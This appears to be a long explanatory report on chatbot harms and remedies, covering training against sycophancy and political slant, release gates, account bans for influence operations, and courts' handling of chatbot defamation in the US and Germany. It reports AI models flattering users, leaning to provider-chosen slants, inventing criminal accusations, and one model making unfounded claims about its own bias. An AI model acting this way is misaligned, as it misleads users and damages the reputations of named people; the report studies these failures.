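| Channel misuse | Suspend the accounts and keep their records | Detectors for the operation's habits, shared with other companies | The company running the service | The operation doesn't reappear there or elsewhere |
| Sycophancy | Return to an earlier version | Change what training rewards | The developer | The model resists pressure but still accepts good evidence |
| Provider-directed slant | Remove the instruction, or the version trained to lean | A public record of instructions, and outside audits | The provider's leadership | Mirrored prompts get equal treatment in the real product |
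| Planted source material | Block the pages | Better ranking of sources, and reliable pages on neglected topics | The provider, with publishers' help | The claim doesn't return from new domains |
| Drift | Start a new conversation, or return to the earlier version | Tests of long conversations and of every update | The developer | Late answers and new versions match the baseline |
| Aggregate harm with no single culprit | Reduce any sycophancy that adds to it | Standards that bind competing companies alike | Regulators and the industry | Repeated surveys of users and non-users |

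### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to stop rewarding it, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show what earned it. Gaebler and colleagues instead calculated the reward as a weighted sum of visible scores on separate criteria. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments.

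Three open models ranked answers using the constitution as a guide, and their rankings set the starting weights. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it.

Changing a weight can change which answer wins. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for sycophancy, and an honest one scores 3 and 0. If the weights are 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for sycophancy, the flattering answer wins by 4.6 to 3. If the developer changes the sycophancy weight to −0.5, the honest answer wins by 3 to 2.5.

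Gaebler and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring answers. They tested each model by having it rate the same text twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. Some gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes missed sycophantic answers.

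In these experiments, the researchers chose among answers they had already collected. Reinforcement learning on new answers optimizes a model more strongly, and might lead it to produce answers that score well without being honest.

The same method can change a model's politics. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three models moved to the right. Changing the weights moved the models across a range comparable to the differences among existing models. A provider could use the method to remove a slant or add one, so outsiders would learn a lot from seeing the argument weights it chose.

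### Training on mirrored prompts

Consistency training uses mirrored prompts, like those in an audit for slant, to change the model as well as measure it. Phan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with about 1,000 prompts and two rewards:

1. For half of the prompts, a second model judges framing. It compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and an answer midway between them gets the highest score. The training system multiplies this by a score for helpfulness.
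2. For the other half, the judge scores only how directly and thoroughly the answer helps.

Multiplying the two scores matters because a refusal can be perfectly balanced. If the system added them, a refusal could still earn a reward for balance, but multiplying gives it zero because its other score is zero. With only one of the rewards, the model would learn either to hedge or to adopt every prompt's stance.

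Training with both rewards raised Qwen's score for consistent framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model in the comparison. On Anthropic's mirrored prompts, which use quite different wording, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can train a political slant out of a model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the left-leaning and right-leaning examples, so if one set is more extreme than the other, the model learns a skewed midpoint. Even an accurate midpoint between two parties isn't always the best-supported position. The test also covered only single-turn conversations and 50 topic pairs from American and other Western politics.

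Phan and colleagues suggest reducing sycophancy the same way, with one example that flatters the user and one that contradicts them. They haven't tested this.

### Why an instruction is a weak fix

Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes much less work than retraining a model, but *SWAY* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic left most of the sycophancy in place and made some models worse. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus improved the most, but only partly.

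More specific instructions can also backfire. *Beacon* (2025) describes a "whack-a-mole" effect. Llama 3.1 8B made most of its errors when the user's message was emotional, so the researchers told it to disregard the user's feelings. Its accuracy then fell from 88% to 79%. Errors on emotional messages roughly doubled as a share of all answers, and a new kind of error appeared. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that models can agree with users for different reasons, such as seeking approval or avoiding conflict, and that these may need different fixes. A single sycophancy score wouldn't show which reason applies.

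Instructions can also replace one fault with another. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction often led models to endorse fewer false beliefs. But with step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao became uncertain about roughly a fifth of the questions they had been answering correctly. Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested Anthropic's instruction to be even-handed. Claude's framing became more consistent, but its answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

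An instruction is still worth trying first, because a company can test it in an afternoon and delete it if it fails.

### When a less sycophantic model becomes stubborn

The most serious side effect of these fixes is that a model may stop accepting corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely objects and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence.

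Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure made it give way 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often, depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. When trained on both behaviors together, the model gave way 26 points less often on the same questions and corrected its mistakes slightly more often. But across four models and four sets of questions, joint training failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of the 16 combinations.

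Commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models suggested answers to multiple-choice questions and varied the supposed source. Claude Opus 5 accepted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion was attributed to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet.

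Neither result is good. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so Sonnet must have accepted nearly all of the wrong ones, and Opus must have rejected many correct ones. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy is partly a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. One piece of evidence is that models followed a user's mistake about as often even when told that only a private grader would see the answer. If that's right, penalizing agreement is too blunt a remedy.

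The conflict may be smaller for models that can finish reasoning before they answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that giving way and self-correction rise and fall together when a model can't finish its reasoning. When it can, they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A test that allows only one-word answers could therefore make a fix look more damaging than it would be in use.

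Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less warm, as OpenAI found when some users called GPT-5 cold. Warmth and sycophancy seem connected. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research in which training models to sound warm made them more sycophantic. But a colder tone alone isn't enough. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect of sycophantic answers on Cheng and colleagues' participants. Participants responded more to what the answer endorsed than to how friendly it sounded, so a developer may be able to remove the false approval and keep much of the warmth.

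### Release gates, rollbacks and public records

A release gate is a test that a new version must pass before launch. A gate for sycophancy should measure how often a model fixes wrong answers when a user objects, as well as how often it abandons correct ones. If it measured only abandoned answers, a model that never changes its answers would pass. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the user objects to every answer. If the model abandons 10% of its correct answers and fixes 50% of its wrong ones, it loses 8 correct answers and gains 10, which makes it slightly more accurate. If it fixes only 30% of its wrong answers, it gains 6 and ends up less accurate.

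Huang and Cai offer a way to choose the questions. They tested whether the version of Tülu-3 70B, an open model, from just before the last stage of training could predict which questions the finished model would give way on. The finished model gave way on about 90% of the questions this version picked, compared with 50% of those picked by a different model trained from the same base. A developer can therefore start looking for weak points before training ends. A company that builds on an open base model shouldn't rely on someone else's tests of a related model.

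A rollback is the fastest remedy when a fault arrives with an update, but it also restores the previous version's faults. For example, the version OpenAI restored to replace the flattering GPT-4o update was itself somewhat sycophantic. If the fault began in pretraining, there may be no earlier version without it.

A published behavior specification states how a model is supposed to act, which lets outsiders tell a fault from a policy, but it doesn't make the model comply, as Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy shows. A prompt changelog, a dated public list of changes to the system prompt, is more useful against provider-directed slant because it lets outsiders replay old versions. The live system should generate the changelog automatically, because xAI's hand-updated list missed instructions.

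### Whether bans stop an operation

OpenAI says it has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. This count of actions doesn't show how many of the networks stopped operating. Most of the public evidence on whether networks stop comes from individual cases, which the companies choose and describe themselves.

Some operators return after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably from Russia, that did so. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video models, so banning them again would have removed only one of their tools. In its June 2026 report on Chinese campaigns, OpenAI noted that one account had posted images from an operation OpenAI had exposed the previous October, but said this wasn't enough to prove a connection. If the two were connected, exposure hadn't ended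 the earlier operation.

Blocking a country doesn't keep determined users out. ChatGPT isn't available in Russia, but the people promoting the International Burke Institute reached it through virtual private networks, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. OpenAI's ban stopped them from using those accounts to write promotional posts, but they kept their website.

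Sharing indicators can catch operators who move to another company, as it did with the Kenyan campaign, but not those who switch to a downloaded model.

Bans probably raise an operation's costs and interrupt its work, but the evidence that they end operations is weak. Companies could improve that evidence by agreeing on a follow-up period, say six months, and reporting what share of banned networks reappeared on any of their services. That figure would still exclude networks that had moved to private models.

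### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 5% of its million daily conversations, and the company decides pranksters are baiting it. It bans the 500 accounts that posted the most embarrassing screenshots. If each account had one conversation a day, the ban prevents at most 500 of the 50,000 daily flattering conversations, or 1%. It also removes some of the few users who recognized the problem and made it public. xAI would have made this mistake if it had acted on Musk's claim that adversarial prompting caused Grok's praise of him.

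The opposite mistake is to retrain a model because a few people manipulated it. Ma and colleagues found that, before any training, Qwen3-8B abandoned correct answers under pressure only 17% of the time on average, compared with about 70% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they trained Qwen to resist pressure, it gave way more often on all four sets of questions, by 5 to 17 points. This suggests that retraining a model to fix a problem it barely has can make it worse for everyone. Retraining also leaves the manipulators with their accounts, so they can try new wording.

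While the source is uncertain, a company should prefer actions it can undo. It can suspend accounts instead of deleting them, and go back to an earlier version of the model instead of retraining it. It should save the conversations before doing either.

### Planted pages and harms without a culprit

Part of the remedy is a larger supply of reliable reporting, because blocking propaganda sites doesn't fill the data voids that let planted claims spread. AI companies may be making such reporting harder to fund. Şimşek cites evidence that people are nearly twice as likely to follow links to sources when Google doesn't show an AI summary. He suggests licensing payments, levies, subsidies and requirements to link to publishers, and argues that no single intervention will be enough.

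Warning users is a popular but weak remedy for harms that build up across a population. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* cites a study in which labels disclosing a model's sycophancy changed what people thought of the system, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair a relationship. Chandra and colleagues also found warnings to be only a partial remedy in their simulations, and they recommend reducing the sycophancy itself.

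If users prefer flattering chatbots, a company has limited reason to make its own less flattering when its competitors don't. This is the main argument for rules that apply to all companies.

### Which sources the law addresses

Existing rules divide the problem in different ways. Their details can change, so a company should check the current text of each.

| Rule | Date | Source it mainly addresses | Main duty |
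|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Manipulation of large populations, through misuse or the model's design | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce the risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | Applied to the largest services from 2023 | Misuse and design, across a whole platform | Platforms assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate |
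| China's rules on human-like AI services | Took effect July 2026 | Emotional manipulation and dependence | Providers protect users of companion-style services |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Took effect January 2026 | Harm to vulnerable users, whatever its source | Operators disclose that the companion is an AI and keep a protocol for suicidal users |
| US order on ideological neutrality | Signed July 2025 | Provider-directed slant | Federal agencies buy models without deliberate partisan bias |

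The EU code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. Its definition concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, which fits a propaganda campaign or a deliberate slant better than a chatbot's habit of praising business plans.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its duties extend to risks from a service's design as well as from people abusing it, so a platform can't meet them just by banning users. X is large enough to qualify, so its risk assessments have to cover Grok's public replies there. It is less clear whether the Act covers a separate chatbot app, because the app would first have to count as a platform or a search engine.

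The Chinese and Californian rules come closest to addressing the personal harms of sycophancy. China's December 2025 draft barred emotional manipulation and required a reminder to users after two hours of continuous use. California requires reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

The American order is the only one of the five that directly targets provider-directed slant. Under it, developers who sell to the government must not build partisan judgments into a model on purpose, and they can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. That gives companies a reason to keep the records that outside investigators need. But the government has political preferences of its own, and a company that adjusted its model to suit them would introduce a new slant.

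The order also doesn't cover bias that training produced by accident, and it doesn't mention flattery. California's law has a similar gap. It requires operators of companion chatbots to prepare for suicidal users, but not to stop the chatbots from endorsing users' bad decisions.

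## Who is the legal speaker of a chatbot's output

Someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime gets little help from break reminders or published prompts and may want to sue for defamation, a claim over a false statement that damages a person's reputation. The court then has to decide whose statement it was. A model can't be a defendant, so the main candidates are the company that runs the chatbot, the user who prompted it and the author of any web page it drew on.

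### Section 230 and information from someone else

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not Facebook. A service has no such immunity for information it developed itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains.

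The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. The words "in part" matter for chatbots because they mean a single statement can have two providers, and a service that is one of them loses its immunity for that statement.

Courts don't deny a site immunity for every small contribution to content. The leading test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people with spare rooms. To use the site, users had to disclose protected characteristics through a drop-down menu. The Daily Journal recounts that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the site immunity because it had materially contributed to discriminatory content. The court left the site immune for whatever users chose to type in an open comment box.

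A contribution is material if it helps to make the content unlawful. The court gave the example of an editor working on a message that said a named person "did not steal the artwork". An editor who fixes the spelling stays immune, but one who deletes the word "not" is responsible for the accusation.

### Four ways to produce one accusation

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains the false claim that a restaurant poisoned its customers. The claim could have got there in at least four ways.

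| What the chatbot did | Who supplied the accusation | Is the company likely to be immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted a review that makes the claim | The reviewer | Yes |
| Summarized an article about the restaurant | The article's author or the chatbot | Only if the article made the claim |
| Made the claim without any source | The chatbot | No |
| Polished a post that a rival dictated | The rival | Yes |

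Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when a company uses AI to pull out quotes or snippets, as a search engine does. Summaries are a harder case because, as the American Action Forum notes, a chatbot that combines several sources into new text is neither a plain distributor nor a full author. As in the example of the deleted "not", if the article said that inspectors had cleared the restaurant and the summary says that the restaurant poisoned people, the chatbot added the part that makes the statement defamatory.

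A user may also dictate only part of the content and leave the chatbot to invent the rest. If the rival types only "write a nasty post about this restaurant" and the chatbot makes up the poisoning, both the rival and the company could count as providers, the rival for requesting the attack and the company for the chatbot's false claim. So a case can be channel misuse and still leave the company without immunity.

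### The arguments over immunity for chatbots

The best argument for immunity is that a chatbot writes only when asked, and that it uses the same process for everyone to build answers from patterns in other people's text. Search engines also select and excerpt other people's words automatically, and they have generally kept their immunity. The argument is strongest when a user has worked hard to get the harmful answer. Legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when companies have "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". Law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that the law could come to treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators".

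But under the current statute, co-creation is a reason to deny immunity, because a company that is partly responsible for content counts as a provider of it. Miers thinks generative AI will eventually need a new kind of immunity, which suggests she doesn't expect the existing one to fit.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, disagrees. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes him as saying in 2023 that the law won't be a defense when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point that year at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube recommending terrorist videos. He said AI can now generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and he assumed Section 230 wouldn't protect this. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so his remark has no legal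 force.

The wording of Section 230 is a better argument than either man's opinion. When a model invents an accusation, the people who wrote its training data never made that accusation, and the user may only have asked a question. If so, nobody else could have provided it. Volokh and Bambauer also conclude, in *Can AI Libel You*, that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

*Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarizes an article by the lawyer Graham Ryan, who expects courts to refuse Section 230 immunity where AI materially contributes to the content. He warns that such rulings could reopen settled questions about social media companies' liability.

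### Defamation suits in American courts

A company without immunity can still win, because the plaintiff has to prove defamation. OpenAI won a lawsuit that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first over a chatbot's defamatory output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and it generated a false summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement.

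In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation suit that Walters, a radio host, brought over ChatGPT's output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) says the judge relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it can be inaccurate and on a journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the output. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that the claim would have failed even if a reasonable reader would have believed the output, because Walters was a public figure and couldn't meet the standard of fault for public figures. The decision doesn't show how a court would rule if a reader had believed the chatbot.

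Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of false statements in Google's search results. According to PPC Land, its salespeople noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, and former customers explained that they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 over its AI Overviews (summaries that appear above search results) and its autocomplete suggestions. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports an alleged loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts.

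The complaint also says that none of the sites Google linked to had reported a lawsuit by the attorney general. If that's right, Google made up the accusation rather than repeating it from a bad source, which weakens any claim to immunity. The case has moved slowly. By January 2026 the two sides had been fighting over which court should hear it, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that Google had missed a key deadline for moving it to federal court.

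Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. In his suit against Meta, he claimed that its AI had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Because the case settled, no court ruled on who had made the statement.

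Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. Google hasn't argued that any of them are true. It told the court that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to make them hallucinate (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Like Musk's complaint about adversarial prompting, Google's defense is a claim of channel misuse, and the prompts behind the 22 statements would show whether it's true.

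In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged that anyone else had received the statements, that Google was at fault or that he had suffered damage. None of these arguments relied on Section 230, and for this motion Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. Delaware's rules required Adams to assume that the allegations were true and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win. The case can now go on to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, but the ruling doesn't show that Google defamed anyone.

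Two of the allegations came from Google's AI, which told Starbuck that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams wouldn't rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. Experiments on models' explanations of themselves give little reason to believe either of the AI's statements. The user count is also doubtful because a chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations.

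Both claims can be checked, though. Google's records should show how many people received false statements about Starbuck, and asking equivalent questions about comparable activists on the left would test for bias.

### Why fault rules fit a chatbot badly

A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule suits a newspaper, where a reporter and an editor had beliefs about the story before they printed it. When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, there may be no person who had any belief about the statement, because nobody at the company saw it before the user did.

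The plaintiff can't avoid this by attributing knowledge to the company as a whole. Under the rule Adams applied, the state of mind has to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Adams found little case law on who those people are when an AI wrote the words, and pointed out that a team builds and manages such a system. They could be the engineers who trained it, the staff who handle complaints or the lawyers who received Starbuck's letters.

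Companies know that their models sometimes make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers a million questions a day about real people and makes a false accusation in 0.1% of its answers. The company can be nearly certain that the chatbot will make about 1,000 false accusations tomorrow, even though any particular answer has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT could hallucinate. His argument failed because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output he sued over would probably be false.

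An output audit could therefore show that a company's chatbot has a harmful disposition without proving actual malice in any particular case. The evidence of malice would be much stronger if the audit repeatedly found the same false claim about the same person and the company did nothing about it.

A complaint can have a similar effect, because someone at the company then learns of a specific falsehood. But the chatbot may later reword the accusation or make a new one. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. If his letters mentioned only the Capitol riot, they would be weak evidence that anyone at Google knew about the invented shooting. Neither side had given the letters to the court, so Adams could say only that they might have covered all 22 statements.

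Private people and businesses usually have to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. This standard fits better because a court can examine what the company did, including how it tested the model and handled complaints. It also gives careful companies a defense. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the Walters decision as suggesting that developers can win if they work hard to reduce errors and warn users clearly.

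Fault is easiest to prove when the provider deliberately slanted the output. If an executive ordered staff to write a system prompt that accused a critic of fraud, their emails could show that they knew the accusation was false. If the same accusation came from a training error, the critic would suffer as much but might be unable to prove fault.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

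The First Amendment limits when courts can hold people liable for speech, so companies have argued that it protects what their chatbots write. The main test so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, the company's app for talking with AI characters. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

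Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the defendants compared the app's characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Garcia replied that output isn't speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. The National Constitution Center describes an old case Garcia cited, in which the court wouldn't let the owners of a talking cat named Blackie assert his right to free speech.

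In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as Legal Newsline reports, and she let most of the claims go ahead. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to the Free Speech Center. That finding could matter more in later cases, because a right to receive words doesn't depend on whether the model or its maker meant anything by them.

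Conway's ruling was provisional and has critics. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. The objection has some force, because she mostly faulted the defendants for not explaining why a model's words are speech. The case later settled together with similar suits in other states, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

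If courts adopted Garcia's argument, a deliberate slant that defames nobody might, oddly, be harder to regulate than an accidental one. A disposition that training produced by accident reflects nobody's intent to communicate, so it would get no protection. A company would have a better claim to protection for a slant it chose on purpose, because it could say that it was expressing its political views, as a newspaper is free to do when it slants its coverage. Neither would be free to publish deliberate lies about a named person.

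### Suing over a defective product

Garcia also claimed that Character.AI was a defective product. In a product-liability claim, the plaintiff argues that the design was unsafe, or that the maker failed to warn people, and that this caused an injury. The plaintiff doesn't have to identify a speaker or show what the maker meant.

According to the legal-education site Quimbee, the defendants answered that the app was a service rather than a product. Conway allowed the claim as far as it concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

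A model's disposition doesn't fall clearly under either product design or speech. Sycophancy comes from design choices, such as which answers the developer rewards, but it harms people through words. A court could treat the reward as a product defect, like a faulty brake, or it could decide that the plaintiff is really complaining about what the chatbot said. AEI, a think tank, quotes the defendants' argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Those precedents mostly concern works that a person wrote and published to everyone, such as songs or games, so they may not settle a case about a model that composed a new answer for one distressed teenager.

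Replay tests are more useful here than in defamation cases. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective has to show that a safer one was feasible. If an earlier version of the same model reliably discourages self-harm where the later one validates it, the company can hardly argue that a safer model wasn't feasible.

A company can still raise the user's misuse as a defense, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, but the defense is weaker if the company could have foreseen the use and designed for it.

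Product liability covers only some injuries, mainly death, bodily harm and property damage. Wolf River's canceled contracts and the damage to Starbuck's reputation don't fit these categories well, and neither do the losses suffered by someone who quit a job because a chatbot praised a bad business plan.

### Statements by Grok and Google in German courts

European law has an equivalent of Section 230, but its protection is conditional. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content that a user stored there, unless it knows about the content and fails to remove it promptly. Courts can still order the service to take the content down.

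Two German courts have refused to treat companies as mere hosts of what their chatbots write. In the first case, Grok replied to a user on X in August 2025 with a list of organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning group, which denied receiving any government money. Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

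The court considered it irrelevant that an AI had written the post, because xAI ran the account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there. The court also reasoned that readers would give the claim extra weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. The order is a weak precedent because it is short and xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true. Still, the reasoning would cover almost anything Grok posts from its own account.

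The second decision, LG München I (2026), is more thorough. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about Google's AI Overviews. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source the overview cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publisher.

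Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Search results need special protection because the internet is unusable without them, but people can search perfectly well without AI summaries.
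- Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.
- If the overview weren't Google's statement, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because none of the linked sites had made the accusation.

Google therefore couldn't use the exemption for hosts. The court didn't decide whether a company has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained and a search eight days later still produced much the same text. The decision isn't final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Connor. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) reports that a Frankfurt court had also declined to rule out Google's liability for AI Overviews in principle.

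The overview's "Yes" also confirmed a suspicion implied by the search terms, as a sycophantic system would. One overview can't show that the system does this habitually, but an audit of its outputs could.

German courts can order a company to stop making a statement without finding fault, which avoids the problem of the missing state of mind. The regional court LG München I needed to find only that the statement was unlawful and attributable to Google. Someone who wants compensation, however, generally has to show at least negligence, so part of the problem remains for those claims.

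### Regulators and the EU's new product rules

Regulators can also act without identifying a speaker. In early 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over systemic risks from Grok, after an outcry about sexualized images of real people that Grok had made at users' request. Those users were misusing Grok, but X's duties under the Digital Services Act cover misuse too. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Anyone whose image Grok altered would have to bring a separate claim to get compensation.

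The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some of the people whom defamation law can't. It applies to products that come onto the market from December 9, 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove fault.

The directive also makes it easier to prove that a model is defective. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it's likely. A company also remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates, which would cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people.

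Only certain types of damage are covered. They include death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to mental health, so a user who developed a psychiatric illness after a chatbot reinforced a delusion could have a claim. Damage to reputation and purely financial loss aren't covered, so Campact and the Munich publisher would still have to rely on defamation law.

### One post from two sources

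The poisoned-customers claim can show whether the law follows the distinction between misuse and disposition. Suppose the same false sentence about the restaurant appears on a social network in two ways. In the first, a rival dictates it to a chatbot and posts it from a personal account. In the second, a worried diner publicly asks a chatbot whether the restaurant is safe, and the chatbot, which tends to confirm suspicions, posts the accusation from its own account.

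| | The rival's post (misuse) | The chatbot's post (disposition) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely speaker | The rival | The company running the chatbot |
| Section 230 | Probably protects the chatbot's company and the social network | Probably doesn't protect the chatbot's company |
| Proof of fault in the US | Fairly easy if the rival made the story up | Difficult before anyone has complained |
| Order to stop in Germany | Against the rival | Against the company, without proof of fault |
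| Product liability | Unlikely, because the chatbot did what the rival asked | Unlikely, because the harm is to reputation |

In both cases a court looks first to the party that an investigator would also blame. But the court gets there by asking who supplied the statement, which it can answer without knowing whether the chatbot tends to confirm suspicions. The answer would be the same for a single random error. The tendency matters only when the restaurant has to prove fault.

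The two approaches give different answers if the rival baits the chatbot into posting the accusation from its own account. This is channel misuse, but if the chatbot were Grok, xAI would still be responsible for the post under the Hamburg court's reasoning. Holding xAI responsible is defensible because readers see Grok's name on the accusation and may never see the rival's prompts, but an order against xAI wouldn't stop the rival from trying again elsewhere.

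They separate further when the chatbot flatters someone in private. If it tells the restaurant's owner that a reckless plan to expand is brilliant, it shows the same disposition that might lead it to confirm a stranger's suspicions. Nobody has defamed the owner, and losing money on the plan isn't the kind of damage that product liability usually covers. An owner who only becomes more certain of a mistaken belief has suffered no injury that these laws recognize, even if the same thing has happened to a million other users.
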